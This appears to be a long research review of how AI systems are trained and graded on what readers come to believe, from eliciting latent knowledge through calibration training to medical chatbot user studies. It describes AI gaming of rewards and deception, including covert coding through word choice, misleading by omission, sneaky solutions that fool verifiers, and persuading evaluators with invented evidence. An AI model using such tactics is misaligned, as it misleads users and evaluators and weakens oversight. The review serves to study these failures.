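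When people write the answer key, a world-graded objective depends on a belief, and its formula is $S(r,h)$, where $h$ is the evaluator's conclusion. If the evaluator reaches $h$ before seeing the answer, the AI can gain by matching that conclusion but not by changing it. If the evaluator reads the answer first, the AI can gain by changing the conclusion too. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem, and so do forecasts whose outcomes nobody can fake.

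Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and label the result, so that a reporter imitating an ordinary viewer would answer wrongly. But a reporter could still pass by imitating a viewer who checks for every trick a human might think of, and it would fail only on tricks that depend on facts no human knows. Trainers could also penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the vault as trillions of atoms, translating its calculations into a statement about a diamond may be even more complicated. These are worst-case arguments, so they don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

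If a simulated reader's beliefs are graded against an answer key written by people, the AI scores best by leaving the reader with the belief a human evaluator would reach, which may be the mistaken belief that the diamond is safe. If the reader is trained alongside the AI, the two could also develop a private code. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes this problem in a contest with 197 entries, where many entrants proposed rewarding an AI for giving answers that help another AI with some task. They hoped that true answers would be the most useful, but the two AIs could instead communicate through word choice. Choosing between two synonyms at twenty points in an answer is enough to encode more than a million different messages.

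Trainers can block simple codes by removing variations in wording and requiring consistent answers. The Alignment Research Center objects that the AIs could still hide messages in facts people can't check, including whether any tampering took place. A fixed reader can't learn a new code, which is another reason to keep it fixed. But the AI may still find odd phrases that happen to influence it.

A separate explainer can't correct a predictor that predicts what people would conclude instead of what is true, and clear explanations would only make its errors more convincing. Scientist AI partly guards against this by labeling claims separately from facts, so users can ask whether the diamond is there instead of whether a witness would say so. When the data contain a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible reasons someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect training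 to favor factual explanations over imitation, because one fact can explain what many people said.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says the premise that its training prefers factual explanations still needs testing. It also concedes that knowledge the network can't express in language could stay hidden. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies its results to systems like Scientist AI, but its second theorem covers only training that has no preference between equally capable systems. The papers therefore disagree about whether Scientist AI's training prefers factual explanations.

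The hardest condition to enforce is that the AI say only what it believes. Trainers who know the facts can check whether an answer is true, but honesty means reporting what the AI itself considers most probable. A human simulator that says 70% because a person would conclude 70% could pass every available check. Even if 70% is correct, an AI could state it in language that suggests near-certainty. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes the belief a language model reports from its commitment, which is how firmly it stands behind an answer. A model can present a misleading claim convincingly while reporting little belief in it, and training can increase its commitment.

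### Misleading with true statements

Even if trainers could read the AI's beliefs perfectly, the AI could mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. Psychologists call this paltering. Suppose an asker thinks an event is 50% likely, and two facts bear on the question. One multiplies the odds of the event by 7 and the other divides them by 3. An asker who weighs both facts correctly will reach odds of 7 to 3, or 70%, so the AI does best by mentioning both.

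If the asker ignores the AI's number and gives each fact only half its proper weight (by taking the square root of its multiplier), the AI can do better by leaving out the unfavorable fact.

| Facts the AI mentions | Asker's belief | Expected belief-graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.0% | −0.2500 |
| Both | 60.4% | −0.2191 |
| Only the favorable one | 72.6% | **−0.2107** |

The AI says 70% in every row and never states anything false. The one-sided answer leaves the asker closest to the right probability, but unaware of the unfavorable evidence. An asker who gave the favorable fact its full weight would do worse, ending up at 87.5%. Grading with a simulated reader that discounts evidence would reward the same omission, and so would rewarding an explainer for bringing people to 70%. Using AI readers doesn't avoid the problem, because truthful evidence can manipulate their beliefs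 too, according to *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026).

Grading each statement only for truth removes the reward for this omission but doesn't penalize it. The full answer and the one-sided answer get the same score, so training may not change whichever habit the AI already has.

Testing the reader on more questions penalizes more omissions, but someone has to think of each question first. In the cancer example, the AI would lose 0.98 points on a question about survival if the reader were 99% sure that the patients would survive, so it would gain a lot by mentioning that the strategy kills them. In the example with two facts, trainers could ask whether the reader knows of any evidence against the event.

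An answer also has limited room, and an AI that maximizes its total score will use it for whatever raises the score most. It will neglect questions that count for little and subjects that the test leaves out. Trainers therefore decide what is relevant to the asker when they choose and weight the test questions. If they give cancer rates a large weight and the price of the treatment no weight, the AI earns no points for mentioning that the patient can't afford the treatment.

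## Training experiments

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two objectives in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained one copy of a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to write paragraphs containing the correct answer to a question, and another to write paragraphs from which a reader could forecast the answer well. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the comparison between the two objectives still matters.

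Each example began with a trivia question whose answer was known. One language model turned the question into a broader request, such as a request for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel. Another model, Llama 2, wrote the paragraph. A reader then saw the paragraph and the original question and gave a probability for each possible answer.

### Rewarding a reader's forecast

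Llama 2 rarely expressed doubt on its own, so the first of two training stages taught it to do so. For each of 10,000 requests, Band and colleagues had the model write eight paragraphs. A stronger model, Claude 2, then condensed the eight into one and attached a confidence to each claim based on how many paragraphs agreed on it. If seven named the same book, the summary might give that answer a confidence of almost 90%. Band and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to imitate these summaries. The method treats agreement among the paragraphs as a sign that a claim is correct, so a model that repeats the same mistake in all eight will learn to state it confidently.

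The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. For example, if the model's own probabilities are 60% for one answer and 40% for another, and the reader accepts the probabilities it is given, a paragraph that states both has an expected score of −0.67. A paragraph that presents the likelier answer as certain scores 0 when it is right and −9.2, the cap Band and colleagues set on the penalty, when it is wrong. Its expected score is −3.7, so the model scores much higher on average by expressing uncertainty and naming the alternative.

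Band and colleagues trained a simulated reader because asking a person or a large model to read every paragraph would have cost too much. One part of it listed the answers in a paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. Both learned from forecasts Claude had made after reading similar paragraphs.

This reader had a weakness that the writer could have exploited. It judged each answer separately, so its probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%. A paragraph that led it to consider both answers certain would have earned a perfect score of 0 whichever one was right. Band and colleagues therefore added a penalty. If $m_k$ is the simulated reader's probability for answer $k$, and $y$ is the correct answer, the reward is

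$$R=\log m_y-\lambda\,\Bigl|1-\sum_k m_k\Bigr|$$

Inflating the probabilities until they add up to $Z$ gains at most $\log Z$, which is never more than $Z-1$, so inflation lowers the score whenever $\lambda$ is above 1. Band and colleagues used 5, so giving two answers a probability of 1 would score −5. They also penalized the writer for drifting too far from the style it had learned in the first stage, which made it less likely to find other weaknesses in the scoring.

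The copy trained for correct content used the same questions. It started from ordinary paragraphs without confidence statements, and its reward depended on whether the paragraph gave the correct answer. The table compares the two copies, with calibration error calculated from the reader's confidence in the answer they considered most likely.

| Test | Rewarded for correct content: accuracy | Calibration error | Rewarded for the reader's forecast: accuracy | Calibration error |
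|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Science exam questions, simulated reader | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

On the question-answering tests, the two copies were about equally accurate, but the one rewarded for the reader's forecast left readers with far better calibrated beliefs. The other copy almost never expressed doubt. In the simulated tests, Band and colleagues assumed that its readers were 100% confident, which makes the calibration error equal to the share of wrong answers. This assumption was reasonable, since the human readers took nearly all of its answers as certain.

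When the two copies wrote biographies, which neither had practiced, the one rewarded for the reader's forecast got more of its claims right. This result warrants more caution because Band and colleagues attribute it partly to that copy's habit of making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from training the model to imitate summaries with confidence statements. On trivia with the simulated reader, a model with only this training had a calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.388 for one trained only to imitate ordinary paragraphs. Rewarding the model based on the reader's forecasts then reduced the error to 0.108 and raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.7%.

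### What the readers were like

Band and colleagues told both human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, and asked the human readers to take the paragraphs literally. They kept the top 15 of 117 candidates for human readers after two rounds of tests, and later dropped five whose judgments agreed too little with Claude's. The results therefore show that the training carried over from a simulated reader to people who read in much the same way.

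A belief-graded AI's main reason to misstate its forecast is to offset the asker's distrust. The readers in this experiment started with no opinion and accepted every number, so the best answer was the honest one. The experiment therefore tested the belief-graded objective under conditions where theory predicts that it will favor honest answers.

The questions also had fixed answers. Band and colleagues explicitly assume that what the model writes does not affect the correct answer, which is safe for trivia such as who wrote *Treasure Island*. The model could therefore raise its score only by changing the reader's forecast.

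### Calibration without a reader

The two copies' rewards differed in more than whether they depended on a reader. The reader-based reward was a proper scoring rule, while the world-graded reward gave no credit for expressing doubt. A world-graded reward can also be a proper scoring rule, and Damani and colleagues used one to achieve good calibration on multi-step factual questions without a reader.

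The method also improved calibration on other subjects. On six datasets that the model had not trained on, ordinary right-or-wrong training raised its calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while adding the quadratic score lowered it to 0.21. On the original questions, the model's stated confidence after right-or-wrong training was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the quadratic score added, the model gave the right answer higher confidence in about 69% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer.

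Much of the calibration benefit in Band and colleagues' experiment therefore probably came from teaching the model to express doubt and scoring that doubt properly. Using a reader also makes it possible to grade a whole paragraph, whose claims may carry different degrees of confidence, some expressed in words instead of numbers. Damani and colleagues scored only a short answer and one confidence number per response. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) left out long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

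Chandak and colleagues trained a model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They found that the reward Damani and colleagues had used gave little incentive for unlikely guesses, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earned only 0.0025 on average. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added another point for a correct answer, which raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without harming calibration.

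"Unknown" may sometimes be the more helpful reply, especially if the asker would overlook a stated confidence of 5%. The reward doesn't measure this, since it depends only on the answer, the stated confidence and the outcome.

### Training on resolved forecasts

Many developers now train forecasting models on real events whose outcomes are already known. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), models produced several forecasts for each question, a program ranked the forecasts by how close they came to the outcome, and the models learned to prefer the higher-ranked ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the quadratic score as the reward and trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 computer-generated ones.

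When Turtel and colleagues combined seven of the trained model's forecasts, the average quadratic penalty on 1,265 later questions fell from 0.215 to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, had a penalty of 0.202, and the betting market's prices had 0.151. The trained model was also better calibrated than o1, with a calibration error of 0.062 compared with 0.093. World-graded training therefore made a small model competitive with a much larger one, but not with the betting market.

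More recent systems also search for evidence before they forecast. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes one trained on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. Its developers hid the market's prices during training, so the model had to rely on research instead of copying them. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) combines market questions with new ones written from news and other web sources, each due to resolve three to seven days after the forecast date.

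These models gain nothing in training by changing an outcome, because the program scores every forecast on a question against the same stored result. In the notation used earlier, $f(p)$ does not depend on $p$, so its slope is zero. The bound on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from an accurate one is therefore also zero.

The scorer has to know the outcome and the model must not, which is difficult to arrange. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues initially selected contained the answer in their text. When they trained on questions without removing these leaks, the model got worse at forecasting. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, because on a second pass it started to memorize the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the text used to build a model may already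 contain the outcomes of resolved questions.

Even with a proper scoring rule and settled outcomes, the training method can reintroduce a reward for misreporting. GRPO, a common method, has the model answer each question several times, then subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the spread of scores. Turtel and colleagues found that the division encouraged overconfidence. Suppose an event is 70% likely and the model tries forecasts of 70% and 90%. With only two forecasts, dividing by the spread always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between their scores. The 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so its average reward is $0.7-0.3=+0.4$. Under the original quadratic score, the 70% forecast is better by 0.04 on average, because the rare large penalty for overconfidence outweighs the frequent small gains.

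In the experiment, the model trained with this division, and without other safeguards, put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. With the same scoring rule but without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, although some answers mixed languages or contained gibberish.

### Correct solutions that people can't follow

Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no training in making its work readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only when its final answer was correct. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving the same problem and eventually became largely unintelligible.

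Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions written before the training. With solutions written after it, they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. The time limit makes the problem look worse than it would under careful review, but many users of AI systems don't review answers carefully.

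To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues added a small model called a verifier, which estimated whether a solution was correct. When the larger model was told to be helpful, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and when it was told to be sneaky, it earned a reward for wrong ones that did. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included both kinds of solution, so the verifiers gradually became harder to fool.

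By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those written at the start. The model was much more accurate than before training, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and suggest that a model might avoid it by keeping the reasoning it uses to solve a problem separate from the proof it shows people. This resembles the separate predictor and explainer in the previous section.

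The result depended heavily on the size of the verifier, the model that simulated a reader. Verifiers built with roughly a hundredth to a thousandth of the larger model's computing power worked. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the model it was checking, the solutions were accurate but still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor tuning as the cause of these failures, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't judge the solutions at all, and that the model writing them can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to itself.

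Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate writers to attack the verifiers. One kind of attacker was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. They counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the attacker's solutions were correct. Verifiers with a thousandth of the writer's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. Those with a hundredth resisted every attack after the earliest round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed. A fixed simulated reader can therefore be easy to exploit, and including an answer key in the reward does much to keep the writer from producing convincing but wrong solutions.

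Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that followed the advice to require truth first and use clarity only to choose among true answers. It gave credit for being convincing only if the solution was correct. This worked worse than a reward that gave the same low score to every solution that was less convincing than average, correct or not. They suspect that under the first reward, helpful and sneaky solutions quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to judge correctness. Better tuning might have changed the result.

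### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training raised evaluators' approval of a model's programs with hardly any gain in correctness. The researchers had noticed that evaluators tended to write a few simple tests, so instead of using human ratings as the reward, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward agreed with real evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.63). After training, the wrong programs were less readable and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

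The same researchers trained models to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for their answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. When the reward model was trained on general chatbot ratings, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% before training to 70.2% after. When it was trained for this task, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models cited invented evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Models trained on whether their answers were actually correct misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

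*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the story experiment. The code cut the stories so short that the model writing the arguments didn't have enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

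When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, supplied the full stories and had the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The reward also rose, and this no longer made the answers less correct. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They corrected only one of the three original experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming experiment, they found that the code had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and that its limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

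Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments show how strong it is in normal training. The story experiment is better evidence for a narrower point, that a model trained for approval learns to persuade when the grader can't see the facts. In the corrected version, the reward model had the whole story and could reward correct answers, so approval and accuracy rose together. Many real questions fall between these cases because raters can check only some of the facts.

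### Rewarding what people can do afterward

A tutor's reward can depend on whether a student later solves a problem, which comes closer to testing understanding than asking a reader for a forecast does. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and their colleagues trained tutors this way in the projects described earlier, and teaching to the test did occur. But the students were simulated, so they couldn't become bored, discouraged or dependent on help.

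A model that can work out what a person misunderstands might still not use that knowledge. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In one example, a user sees an error message, assumes a software package is missing and asks the AI to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment, so reinstalling won't help.

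Ruan and colleagues either asked models simply to help or told them to work out the user's beliefs first and use them in the solution. The second instruction improved the solutions in most cases, by 13 points on average for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another language model scored the solutions, but its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 300 cases. This suggests that models fail to correct at least some misunderstandings because they don't use what they can infer about the user's beliefs. Rewarding models for the person's later understanding could in principle address this.

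### Failures seen in training and failures left out

The experiments confirm several of the failures that theory predicts, but their designs left out others.

| Predicted failure | Evidence from these training experiments |
|---|---|
| Confident guessing when only correctness counts | Damani and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues observed it |
| Correct answers that people can't follow | Kirchner and colleagues observed it |
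| Exploiting a simulated reader | Kirchner and colleagues observed it when the reward was for being convincing |
| Teaching to the test | Researchers observed it with simulated students |
| Persuading evaluators of wrong answers | Observed, but flaws in the experiments make its strength unclear |
| Misstating a forecast to offset distrust | Band and colleagues told readers to accept what they read, so there was little distrust to offset |
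| Changing an outcome to make it easier to predict | Settled answers ruled it out |
| Changing the asker's trust or habits over time | None of the experiments followed real people from one answer to the next |

Researchers could test whether a model learns to exaggerate by making a small change to Band and colleagues' method. The simulated reader would move only halfway toward the AI's number, like the earlier asker. Telling that reader 90% instead of 70% would improve the expected logarithmic score by only about 0.02, so a model might not learn to exaggerate during training. Vodrahalli and colleagues calculated their inflated confidence separately instead of training a language model that might learn to produce it.

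Most evidence about forecasts that change outcomes comes from simple simulations such as Hudson's. The same problem could arise when language models are trained on live events. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model forecasts events that have not happened yet. The system stores the forecasts, waits for the outcomes, then calculates the rewards and updates the model. If people acted on a forecast before the outcome was known, it could help bring about the result that determines its reward.

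Live training can avoid rewarding such influence. Suppose the model makes several forecasts for each event, people see only one of them, and training compares each forecast's score with the group's average. In the earlier example, publishing a forecast of 80% would make the event 68% likely. The published forecast would then be off by twelve points and an unpublished forecast of 60% by eight, so training would favor the 60%. Because all the forecasts are scored against the same outcome, the published one gains no advantage by making that outcome more predictable. As before, choosing between whole models by the scores of their published forecasts would remove this protection.

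## Controlled studies of what people take from answers

Most readers in the training experiments were models, and the human ones followed strict instructions. People using a chatbot at home describe a problem in their own words, leave things out, skim the reply and then decide what to do. In several controlled experiments, researchers put people in roughly this position and separately measured the AI systems' own accuracy. None of these experiments used the results to train a model, but they show how much the accuracy of an AI's answers can differ from the accuracy of what its readers end up believing.

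### Medical advice from a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one of ten medical scenarios and asked what they would do. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

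Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The experiment therefore measured their decisions and, more roughly because nobody gave probabilities, their beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

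Bean and colleagues also gave the full written scenarios directly to the models, running each scenario 60 times on each model. The table shows how often at least one condition from the doctors' list appeared at each stage.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between participant and model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
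| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. According to the German news site heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group did better than those people, with 47%. The models alone chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

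Information was first lost when participants described their symptoms to the model. In about three conversations out of ten, the model never mentioned a relevant condition, although it almost always did when given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in only seven of those did the participant add more symptoms later. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

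The models also misread what people told them. Two models focused on a term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia." Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The second loss occurred between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. Relevant conditions appeared in only about half as many final answers as conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Someone picking from the models' suggestions at random would have scored about 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty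 confident."

Grading the models on the written scenarios would not have caught either loss. Trainers could catch the first without measuring people's beliefs, by checking whether the model's replies to real people contained a relevant condition. They could also deduct points for wrong suggestions, which would discourage a model from listing twenty conditions to be safe. But two replies with the same correct content would still get the same score, even if people understood one and misunderstood the other.

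Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. But even a model with perfect medical knowledge could have raised the first row of the table, on naming conditions, by only about five points. More knowledge could, however, have improved the advice about what to do, since the models alone got that wrong almost half the time. Newer models may also ask better questions and put the most likely explanation first, which could help a great deal, but Bean and colleagues think it's unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will carry over to real users.

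The participants were also imagining their symptoms. A real patient is frightened or in pain, but can report how the headache feels instead of picking details out of a written description. It's hard to say which way this would move the results.

### Simulated patients did better than people

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model playing the patient. It read the scenario, consulted the chatbot and answered the same two questions, ten times for each combination of chatbot and scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

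How often simulated patients chose the right action in a scenario was also only a weak predictor of how often real people did, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. Real people's choices varied, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either all ten times or never.

This is a serious problem for scoring an AI with a simulated reader. A developer who used these simulated patients would overestimate how much people understood and would have almost no way to tell which answers needed improving. Band and colleagues' trained reader was a better guide to real people, but those people were told to read literally. Bean's simulated patient had a harder task, because it also had to decide what to tell the chatbot, and it was only instructed to act as a patient. A model trained on records of real conversations might imitate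 people better, but Bean and colleagues did not try that.

Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. On 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, the models usually reached the standard 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for that scenario answered correctly.

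### Newer trials and trained users

People with medical training seem to get more out of the same kind of help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of those without it were. Medical students have a better idea than laypeople of which findings to mention and which suggestions are plausible, so they may lose less information both in describing a case to the model and in interpreting its answer.

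Results for qualified doctors are more mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, summarizes several randomized trials. In an early one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In a later one, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That narrows the gap between doctors and the AI alone, but doctors with AI help still did not clearly beat it.

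All of these trials measured diagnoses or decisions, and a person can make better decisions by copying an accurate adviser without understanding more. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) separates better decisions from better understanding more carefully. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions about skin conditions before and after seeing a model's answer. The invitation did not mention that some of the answers, or their cited sources, were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

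Asking people for an answer both before and after they consult the AI improves on Bean's design because it shows what the consultation changed. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, does this with 6,360 members of the public. Each person reads one of 48 short cases, makes a first guess, then consults either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine and answers again. The trial is complete, but its registration gives no results. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of belief by having people with medical training revise their confidence as well as their answers. The participants also highlight the parts of the model's analysis that influenced them.

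An AI can reduce how much relevant information users leave out by asking questions before it answers. In interviews and trials for *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Webster, Virmani and colleagues (2025) found that people valued such questions even when they delayed the answer. They then built a chatbot at Google that asks them. In a randomized comparison, participants rated it more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. These ratings measure approval, though, and people can like a conversation without learning anything accurate from it.

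In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of a patient. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three systems, while the laypeople rated them all favorably, with little difference between them. The laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, that last result might not hold up, but training a model on these laypeople's ratings of clarity might have pushed it toward the less accurate answers.

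### How sure readers are that an answer is right

Readers need to know how far to trust an answer as well as what it recommends. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. They computed the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned internally to the possible answers, which chatbot users normally don't see. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The main outcome is therefore a belief stated as a probability, which is what a belief-graded objective needs.

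The study covered 301 people and three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now very old, answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues looked for two gaps between the models and their readers. The calibration gap is the difference in their calibration error. The discrimination gap is the difference in how often they give a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

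| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers of matched explanations | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Readers of matched explanations | 69% | 65% | 69% |

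With ordinary explanations, readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them fairly well. Readers were also much too confident on the multiple-choice questions. Part of that overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues wanted examples at every level of confidence, so they included many hard questions, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time on a larger sample of trivia, so someone who had learned to trust it in normal use would look overconfident here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

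In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that opened with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." Readers were least confident after the first and most confident after the last. To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the two happened to agree. The "matched" rows of the table show the results. Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. It closed about 70% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and half of it for PaLM 2, while readers of GPT-4o mini ended up better calibrated than the model.

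Nobody in the study used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cutoffs between the three phrases using the same responses on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would with new readers. But it doesn't depend entirely on those cutoffs. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error averaged 0.203 across all the cutoffs they tried, well below the 0.264 for ordinary explanations.

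People became more confident with each increase in the length of explanations, but their judgments did not become more accurate. The long explanations for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure." Readers of the long explanations ranked 54% of pairs correctly, compared with 57% for readers of the briefest ones, and the evidence favored no difference between the two groups.

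Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be one cause. If raters prefer long, detailed explanations, models will learn to write them, whether or not they help people judge the answer. Another possible cause is that once a model has given an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it. The study doesn't test either explanation.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's beliefs but not the accuracy of their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Outside an experiment, that doubt could still be useful, because a person could look up the answer or ask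 an expert. A reward based only on the person's final answer in the session would give the model no credit for that benefit.

### Explanations, sources and visible mistakes

An explanation might help people catch a wrong answer by giving them something to check, or it might just make the answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in the United States, who answered difficult two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answer was right half the time, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The experiment measured people's decisions and their confidence in them.

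The last column of the table, calculated from these results, gives the accuracy people would reach if the AI were right 90% of the time and they responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| What accompanied the answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | If the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
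| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

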